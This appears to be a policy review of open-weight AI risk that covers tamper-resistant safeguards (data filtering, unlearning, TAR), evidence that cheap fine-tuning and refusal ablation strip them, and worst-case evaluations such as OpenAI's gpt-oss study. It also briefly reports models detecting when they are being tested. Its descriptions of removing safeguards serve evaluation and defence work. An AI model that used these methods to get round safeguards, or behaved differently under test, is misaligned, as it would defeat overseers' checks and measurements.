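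The objection to margins of safety is that they can justify almost any restriction, because nobody can disprove a small probability of a very large disaster. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to reduce the uncertainty first, and governments to consider further measures if the added risk proves large enough to worry about. Raman and colleagues prefer to err on the side of safety while data are scarce. People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about this, because they differ over who should bear the consequences of a mistake. The case for caution is stronger when the possible harm is enormous and the release is permanent. It is weak for ordinary fraud, where a mistake would show up in crime figures and people could strengthen their defences.

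### Closed models as the baseline

Comparing an open model with a closed model of equal ability can understate the open model's marginal risk. A hosted model may be able to write a dangerous program but refuse to do it, and its developer may ban a customer who keeps asking. If those controls work, criminals can't use the closed model's capability, and the open model adds a great deal to what they can do.

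Kapoor and colleagues reply that nobody should assume the controls work. They cite 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, in which cheap fine-tuning removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have since made their safeguards harder to bypass, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

How well the controls work also depends on the request. A program's owner and a criminal might both ask a model to search it for security flaws, and a filter has trouble telling their requests apart. For requests like that, a closed model's abilities are largely available already, so a closed model is a reasonable baseline. A request for a sexual image of a named person is much easier to recognise and block, so the best open model already in circulation is a better baseline for that risk.

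An analyst therefore needs to test a closed model's filters as well as its abilities before using it as a baseline. The resulting estimate of marginal risk also goes out of date quickly. If closed developers improve their filters, an open model that added little risk at release can come to add much more, even if its weights stay the same.

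## Safeguards built into the weights

Users of an open-weight model can switch off any filter that runs alongside it, so a developer that wants lasting protection has to build it into the weights. But users can change the weights too. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort, data and computing power they need to undo a safeguard. Even high tamper resistance doesn't guarantee that a safeguard will stay in place.

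A claim of tamper resistance needs to specify which attacks were tested and how much effort the safeguard withstood. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the security ratings long used for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or a longer attack. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that the effort a safeguard must withstand has an upper limit, because nobody will spend more on removing it than it would cost to train an equivalent model from scratch.

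### Refusing, forgetting and never having learned

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning is usually enough to bring it out.

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that already has it. In Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a common method, the developer trains the model so that dangerous text produces random-looking internal activity, while its processing of other text stays much the same. Circuit breaking, a related method, pushes the internal activity for dangerous text away from its original pattern.

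Data filtering removes the dangerous documents before training starts, so the model never learns from them.

A model that has unlearned a subject can answer questions about it as poorly as one that never learned it, but the two respond differently to further training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuned both kinds on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. The models treated with circuit breaking soon regained their ability to answer questions about dangerous biology, while the models trained on filtered data didn't improve. General articles are unlikely to have taught the first group so much specialised biology so quickly, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. Honest users could also undo the unlearning by accident, for example when a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents.

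### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data

The filter has two stages:

1. *Keywords.* The team used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A program then searches every training document for these terms. It accepts documents with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main training set.
2. *Classifier.* A small language model, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest. It estimates how likely each one is to contain unwanted material, and the program discards those above a threshold.

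Keyword searches take little computation, and the classifier has to process only about one document in twelve. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the filtering used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document the keyword search flagged, without using the classifier. A milder filter used the classifier in the last phase of training, which cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

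The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of specialist biology. Its questions are harmless in themselves but stand in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options together, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. These models showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

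Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. Filtering did better when the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, and the team reports a more than tenfold improvement over circuit breaking.

This is a strong result, but the team was testing its own safeguard. O'Brien and Casper, who led the work, also led the later survey that warns against relying on inventors' own tests. The models were weak for their size because the team stopped training them once the unfiltered version scored 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test. A multiple-choice test can't show whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

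To add to the protection from filtering, the team also trained the models on biology documents that a chatbot had rewritten to contain errors. This did not convincingly add protection, and it often raised the models' test scores. Their explanation is that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Where filtering falls short

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

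The team replies that if a search tool can find the dangerous passage, the person using it can too, so the model adds little. That is true of a fact that fits in one paragraph. For a long task, Casper and colleagues suggest that a model trained in a subject might search it better than one that was not, much as human experts do. If so, a filtered model would be less useful to an attacker even with a search tool, but they know of no test of this in large models.

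Filtering is also worse at changing a model's behaviour than at removing technical knowledge. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and then trained the models to refuse. Some of these models were easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that explaining a laboratory procedure requires precise facts from a small number of documents, whereas being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes broad domains of knowledge, where filtering seems to work better, from narrower behaviours.

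Even within science, the results of filtering vary. Casper and colleagues cite one study where filtering failed to produce a durable safeguard against niche topics, and another where one form of filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss. They find it hard to say why, since developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

Cyber security poses a different problem because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. A model trained without documents about software vulnerabilities would presumably be worse at finding them, whether for a program's owner or for a criminal. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, but it is hard to see which documents a developer could remove without making the model less useful for defence.

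Finally, filters remove some good data by mistake. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding the whole document loses the harmless text too. Token filtering hides only the unwanted words.

### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also try to make a finished model hard to retrain. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues describe the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They applied it to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first using an unlearning method to suppress the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. They then ran 750 rounds of simulated attacks, each time measuring how much of that knowledge came back and adjusting the original weights so that the next attack would recover less.

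The training looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_T · E[L_T(attack(θ))] + λ_R · L_R(θ)

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack, in this case 64 steps of fine-tuning, and E is the average over different attacks.

*L_T*, the loss after tampering, is low when the attacked model's predictions for the next word in a dangerous text are still spread widely. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried making the attacker's error as large as possible, but the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

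*L_R*, the loss on ordinary tasks, has two parts. One is the usual error in predicting harmless text. The other is the squared distance between the model's internal activity on that text and its activity before this round of training. Without L_R, the training could satisfy the objective's first term by making the model bad at ordinary tasks.

The weightings λ_T and λ_R determine how much ordinary ability the developer gives up for more resistance. For biology and cyber security, the team set λ_T to 4 and λ_R to 1.

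The team then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the percentage of WMDP questions each model answered correctly and includes RMU for comparison. Guessing would get 25% right on average.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | RMU after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 |
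| Cyber security | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 |

On these figures, the attacks reversed most of RMU's effect but rather little of TAR's. TAR also lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. That average excludes subjects close to the suppressed one, so for cyber security it doesn't measure how much useful capability a defender would lose.

TAR did much less to protect refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of the harmful requests in a standard test succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary version.

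### What independent tests found

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the biology attacks from the TAR paper, running each five times with different random seeds. In that paper, Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, scoring about 45%. In the new tests, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

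The original figures fell within the range of the new results, so Tamirisa and colleagues had not misreported them. But averages and single runs are the wrong measure, since an attacker can try several times and keep the best result. A second defence, RepNoise, failed in much the same way. At two of the settings its inventors had tested, the worst of five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model.

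TAR also did more damage than the first tests had shown. Its first public version scored no better than chance on the biology questions in their standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put them in the model's usual chat format. Much of the knowledge was therefore still in the model. The second version fixed this but often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama. It also complied with more harmful requests outside biology than the original did (32.2% compared with 22.2% on one benchmark), possibly because the new training had overwritten some of its refusals.

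Claims about how many fine-tuning steps TAR can resist have also varied. Qi and colleagues quote a claim of up to 5,000, but a later version of the TAR paper, which cites their tests, mentions only hundreds.

Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences last several hundred steps in outside tests. This estimate covers training methods like TAR and unlearning, but not data filtering. They add that longer-lasting methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

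Some attackers may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried well-known techniques that leave the weights unchanged. On three benchmarks, these techniques raised the success rate of attacks on safeguarded models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. A safeguard can therefore do well in every fine-tuning test and still be easy to get around.

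Defences are hard to compare when each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis in reproducible and realistic evaluation. It offers a common set of nine attacks and applies them to 21 models.

### Stronger suppression during training

Two useful tests of safeguards built in during the first stage of training appeared in autumn 2026. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that read protein sequences instead of text. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. In the largest ones, the removal made predictions about mutations in viral proteins clearly worse and left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged.

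Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost $47–79. It slightly reduced performance on other proteins, but that is unlikely to matter to someone interested in viruses.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to improve on filtering by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical research text it took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one on that kind of text:

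| Safeguard | Tokens needed, 113 million weights | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering with suppression (DETER) | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the larger model, suppression required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone. General prediction worsened very little, but the model got worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

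The relative gain is impressive, but the absolute cost of the fine-tuning is tiny. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's training data. Fine-tuning on that many tokens costs around four cents, using the common rule of six calculations per weight per token and the processor prices that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The cost is this low partly because the model is so small.

These token counts are not directly comparable with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the filtered model predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one did, whereas O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether the model answered difficult questions correctly. Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens by the first measure but withstood hundreds of millions by the second. The studies also used different models and subjects, but a developer that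 quoted only the higher figure would give a very incomplete picture.

The results on model size are more encouraging. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the larger model has about nine times as many weights as the smaller one and needs about nine times as much computation per token. Undoing suppression took about 50 times as much computation in the larger model, but undoing document filtering alone took only about seven times as much. In the protein models, recovery took 9 to 16 times as much computation at 650 million weights as at 150 million, and 3 to 6 times as much at 3 billion as at 650 million. All of these models are tiny compared with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, so extending these trends to frontier models would be little more than a guess.

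### Withholding or locking part of the model

A developer can keep dangerous documents in the training data but confine what the model learns from them to a small, separate group of weights, then delete that group before release. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the main advantage is that one training run produces two models. Trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, could get the complete model, while everyone else downloads the one without those weights.

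This avoids some of the waste of filtering, but it probably doesn't solve the problem of tampering. Once the module is removed, somebody with the right data could try to teach the public model the missing subject, much as they could with a filtered model. The developer must also keep the withheld module from leaking.

Other proposals would stop users from running the whole model independently. Casper and colleagues discuss three of them:

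- *Split deployment* keeps some layers on the developer's server and gives users the rest. Each new token then requires communication between the two, which slows the model down. In work on small models, attackers could easily reconstruct small hidden portions. Nobody yet knows how much harder this gets with larger models or larger portions.
- *Hardware locking* ties the model to approved processors with built-in security. Few users own such equipment, and smaller developers may not be able to afford the arrangement.
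- *Homomorphic encryption* allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer could publish encrypted weights and remain the only party able to encrypt users' inputs. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, so Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times too large.

Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking and encryption to be useful in niche applications at best. All three proposals also take away much of what people want from open weights, namely the freedom to run and change a model without the developer's involvement.

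### Does a higher cost deter anyone?

Casper and colleagues roughly estimated that thousands of fine-tuning steps take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Other estimates of the computing cost of attacking the *Deep Ignorance* models are also low. Maiwald and colleagues put one run at about $50, and the Effective Altruism Forum essay gives a figure of about $200. Both figures probably come from O'Brien and colleagues' statement that their attacks took 17 hours on two processors. It is unclear from that statement whether one run took 17 hours or all four did together.

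Sums like these won't stop anyone serious about causing harm. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly manage thousands. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that even a $10,000 bill may not deter a group that can afford to produce and spread a biological weapon. Only one person has to pay, because others can download the result, as they already do with "uncensored" models.

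The essay also calculates how much removing the safeguard would have to cost today for the cost to stay above $10,000 for three years. If processors keep getting cheaper by a factor of about 1.4 a year, the target is roughly $27,000. If training methods also keep improving, which the essay estimates would bring the combined factor to 4.2 a year, the target is about $740,000. If undoing filtering costs $200 for a model with 7 billion weights, and the cost rises in proportion to size, undoing it for a model with 700 billion weights would cost $20,000, which is less than either target.

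Good training data may be a bigger obstacle to attackers than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with an existing collection of documents on biological threats. That collection and its related tests had cost more than $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. Collecting such material might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. This difficulty is the best argument that filtering deters people, but it depends on the subject. Public databases already contain viral protein sequences and a great deal of writing about software vulnerabilities. Nobody has measured how good the data must be for an attack to succeed, and capable AI assistants could make it easier to collect data and fine-tune models.

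For now, safeguards in the weights are most useful against accidents and casual misuse. Filtering in particular can survive ordinary fine-tuning by a hospital or law firm, and a filtered model still lacks the dangerous knowledge if an amateur only removes its refusals. Against a determined group with suitable data, a developer can expect some delay at most, and a developer that needs more than that should not publish the weights.

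## Testing a model as others could modify it

Users can undo most safeguards in a model's weights, so a developer that tests only the version it plans to publish can badly underestimate what the release makes possible. The release version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, scored zero on a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and gave the model extra training in biology, it scored higher than experts, who got roughly 20%.

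Testers usually try to get past refusals with cleverly worded prompts. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the universe, so nobody can try them all. The worst behaviour a tester finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst the model can do. With open weights, the bound is even weaker because an attacker can change the model as well as the prompt.

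In a worst-case evaluation, the tester first modifies the model as a capable attacker would, then measures what it can do. The term "worst-case" is slightly too strong, because a more skilful attacker might get more out of the model. Like a test of the unmodified model, the evaluation therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model could be made to do, though usually a much higher one.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

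OpenAI carried out the best-known worst-case evaluation before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares the larger gpt-oss model with existing models in biology and cyber security, and estimates how much more capable an attacker could make it. OpenAI did not test for AI self-improvement, the third danger its safety policy tracks, because it thought the model was far from a worrying level there.

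The team imagined an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. It then trained the model as this attacker might, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests cut refusals to almost zero without making it worse at general science questions. For biology, the team added specialist questions and practice with a web browser. For cyber security, it trained the model on 264 hacking exercises.

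In biology, OpenAI compared the modified model with its closed model o3 and with three open models. It used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
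| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than the others |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit (average) | Similar | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

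The modified model was generally the strongest open model in biology, but only by a small margin. It was still worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had built training data for that skill.

In cyber security, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live network would probably attract attention.

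These cyber results are now mainly of historical interest. Kimi K3 carried out one complete attack on a simulated network in 2026, so developers can no longer assume that open models cannot sustain long tasks.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the results informed the decision to release. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known threats. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach that level in either field. OpenAI also asked whether release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

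The summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* originally said that the findings contributed to the decision to release the model. The version for a 2026 conference says instead that they led the team to believe the "net new harm" was limited. However, the tests measured only what the model could do, not how much harm it would cause.

### What the study left open

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, and it acknowledges that it therefore underestimated their worst case. It argues that this makes the comparison cautious, because a rival that wins without extra training really is more capable. That argument is sound where a rival won, but where gpt-oss won, the study doesn't show how much of its lead would remain if the others had received the same training. In cyber security, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model, so the study can't show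 whether gpt-oss advanced the open frontier there.

The modified model may not have been the worst case either. OpenAI's training dataset was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. The company used basic tools and didn't try adding back the documents on dangerous subjects that it had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and some results had margins of error several points wide.

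*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) interprets the study's findings less favorably, as evidence of how close open models had come to closed ones. It puts gpt-oss 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biological knowledge. The study itself puts the modified model one point ahead of o3 on that test, so the two figures probably describe different versions of gpt-oss, but the gap is tiny in both cases. Being below "High" also did not give o3 a large margin of safety, because in July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

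### The safety gap

A worst-case score is easier to interpret beside the score of the unmodified model. The safety gap is a model's dangerous capability with safeguards removed minus its dangerous capability with safeguards intact. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap in Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families, using models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights.

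Ideally they would have put realistic dangerous questions to each model and compared its replies with correct answers supplied by experts. No such test existed, and publishing one would itself be risky, so they multiplied two simpler measures:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

*Accuracy* is the share of correct answers on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of harmless specialist questions that *Deep Ignorance* also used. The toolkit takes the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so it can measure knowledge even if the model would refuse to reply. *Compliance* is the share of 1,111 openly harmful requests that the model tries to fulfil. The requests are a new set covering biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and another language model judges whether each reply complied.

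The team removed safeguards by fine-tuning on only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. It also used refusal ablation, which needs no training. This technique identifies a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusal, then edits the weights so the model can no longer produce it. Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but ablation hardly affected it.

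On the biology questions, accuracy in the Llama family rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it greatly increased compliance with the harmful requests. Most of the original models fulfilled fewer than 5% of them, while modified models fulfilled up to 95%.

Suppose, for illustration, that compliance rises from 4% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model. The safety gap is then 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.04) = 0.50 for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.91 = 0.77 for the largest. The gap widens with size because larger models have more knowledge, which refusals hide about equally well at every size. Someone who tested only the original models would measure a dangerous capability close to zero at every size and conclude that size made no difference.

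With the same change in compliance, a model that knows nothing would still have a safety gap of 0.23, because guessing gets a quarter of multiple-choice questions right. The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues say this may overstate the danger. They found the same trend in both model families but would want to test more families before calling it general.

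A small safety gap doesn't make a model safe. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described tests of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a non-profit. The model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or sensitive biology, so removing its refusals could hardly have raised its score on them. Developers should therefore report the modified model's score as well as the gap. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

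### Predicting attacks nobody has tried

A developer can't test a model against methods that attackers haven't invented yet. Che and colleagues therefore studied whether tampering with a model reveals how well it will resist prompts the tester has never seen.

They made 64 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using eight methods to suppress its knowledge of sensitive biology, and added one public version. They then tried five attacks that used only prompts and six that altered the weights or internal activity. The table gives the percentage of biology questions that some of these versions answered correctly, where guessing would score 25:

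| Version | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Fine-tuning recovered most of the knowledge that circuit breaking was meant to remove, whereas prompt attacks had recovered almost none. TAR resisted fine-tuning better, but it again made the model less fluent.

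On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. UK AISI then supplied a prompt attack that it had kept secret from the colleagues working on the defences. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 versions, and the attack did better on the other five. Fine-tuning therefore gives a fairly cautious estimate, though not an upper limit, of what unknown prompts might achieve, which makes it useful for testing closed models too.

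Tampering results also modestly improved predictions of how well the strongest prompt attack would do. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when some of the four involved tampering.

The 65 versions are far from independent, because they all descend from one small model and most are successive stages of the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, but nine were too few to establish a correlation.

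### Matching the test to the risk

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, May 2026) argues that developers still use evaluation practices designed mostly for closed models, which miss the distinct risks of open ones. It proposes "proportional evaluation", or testing that reflects those risks. Tse and colleagues apply a similar principle by basing the amount of evaluation on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that surpassed them would need an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards, while one that matched them would need standardised tests.

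The cost of testing is a reasonable objection, and Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, weigh the information an evaluation provides against the burden on the developer. But the cost depends heavily on the test. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit can strip the refusals from a model of up to about 300 billion weights on one server with eight H100s, and Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took no more than 16 steps. Any company that can train a large model can afford these tests, although the toolkit would need more work to handle a model the size of Kimi K3. Training a model to be as dangerous as possible costs far more and requires experts in biology or hacking. It makes sense to run the cheap tests on every release and the expensive one if they reveal worrying knowledge or skills.

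Access is a harder problem. Before release, outsiders can modify a model only if the developer shares the weights or lets them fine-tune it on the developer's computers. After release anyone can modify it, but the results come too late to stop the release. The most realistic tests also depend on material that nobody should publish. Dombrowski and colleagues released their harmful requests without answers, and OpenAI only outlined its training and kept the modified weights private. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent outsiders from repeating the whole evaluation.

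The most serious objection is that a reassuring result may be wrong. Attackers keep improving their methods after testing ends, and Tse and colleagues accept that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm the model will eventually cause. They want explicit triggers for further evaluation. A new result could change how hosts and defenders respond, but the developer couldn't recall the released weights. Testers also lack an agreed standard, as *TamperBench* points out, so a developer could choose weak attacks and report that the model withstood them.

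A model might also behave differently because it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activity of 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights and found signals that distinguish tests from ordinary use. These signals were stronger in larger models, but they don't show that the models concealed anything. Fine-tuning that rewards success at a dangerous task should make concealment harder to sustain, though a tester can't be certain that it has brought out everything the model can do.

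None of these objections favours testing only the release version, which has the same weaknesses and misses the effects of tampering as well.

### Who publishes such tests

Few developers test their models with the modifications others could make. In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta said it had tested Llama for weapons risks but gave no methods or results. Alibaba published a short test of how often Qwen-2.5 complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. In a survey first published in October 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had tested it against malicious fine-tuning before release.

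The situation had hardly improved by spring 2026. Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four of the approaches they number 1 to 4, and most satisfied none. That family is probably gpt-oss, judging by the earlier survey, which Casper also co-wrote. If so, no family released in the first four months of 2026 satisfied all four.

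That count predates GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Z.ai let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. This is better than no outside testing, but evaluating the release version would not show what fine-tuning could add. The joint assessment of K3 by UK AISI and CAISI does not show this either.

Developers have no obligation to fill these gaps, according to a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy. They test safety in private, against their own standards, and need not publish the results. The article calls for tests of how well a model resists "abliteration", another name for refusal ablation, before any open release. Such tests would need few resources and make models easy to compare, but they would measure only how firmly a model refuses, so developers would still need to find out what it can do once it stops refusing.

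## What open weights do for research and for defenders

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the tampering tests that few developers carry out themselves. Supporters of open release count this among its main benefits, but they often treat three claims as one: that weights allow research a hosted service does not, that openness makes models safer, and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The first claim has by far the strongest evidence, but that evidence doesn't establish the other two.

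### Research that needs the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviews more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights, and more than 130 that used closed models. It sorts the work into eight kinds of use, of which five are possible only with the weights, two mostly need them, and one does not. Uses that need the weights include compressing a model, combining it with another, and measuring how it runs on particular hardware. CSET selected the open-model papers because they required the weights, so the review shows how varied such research is but not how common it is.

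*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) measures how often scientists use open models. Dunivin searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the papers that relied on a single model family used an open-weight one. The share using OpenAI's GPT models was also 44%, down from 81% in 2023.

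Dunivin warns against treating this as a turn towards open science. Alibaba's Qwen made up half of the open-weight choices. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers but accounted for 44% of the rise since 2023. Price, language and availability may matter to these researchers as much as the chance to inspect a model. Someone who uses Qwen to sort newspaper articles by topic could often have used a hosted model instead.

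The case for weights is stronger when the model itself is the object of study. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe three obstacles to studying a hosted model:

- *It changes.* OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the work on them. A downloaded copy stays the same, though the hardware and software that run it can still affect the results.
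- *It is more than a model.* A hosted product may add hidden instructions, filters and web search. An outsider can't tell which part is responsible for an answer.
- *It returns only text.* Somebody with the weights can also see the probability of every possible next token. To test a model's grasp of the physical world, for example, a researcher can check whether it considers leaves a likelier stuffing for a makeshift pillow than water, even if its first choice would be neither.

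Open weights also let researchers examine a model's internal activity. For instance, the study of 15 open models used this access to find internal signals that distinguish tests from ordinary use, and it would have been impossible with text output alone.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain why access to a model's internals matters to an auditor. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a model panders to users' political views. Finding no pandering across many prompts proves little, since the next prompt might produce some. If another program can't predict from the model's internal activity whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor has better evidence that the model won't treat the two differently. These methods are imperfect, and nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model completely.

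Findings from open models can also apply to closed ones. According to Casper, Ezell and colleagues, researchers created several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. This method helps developers of closed models find weaknesses, but criminals can use it too.

The conclusions of the two papers fit together roughly as follows:

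| Task | Hosted service | Weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Measure performance so that others can repeat the test | Only if the provider keeps fixed versions available | Yes |
| Compare the models inside two products | Only if the provider also separates each model from its filters and hidden instructions | Yes |
| Study internal activity | No | Yes, though some questions also require the training data |
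| Fine-tune a model to look for hidden abilities | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning | Yes |
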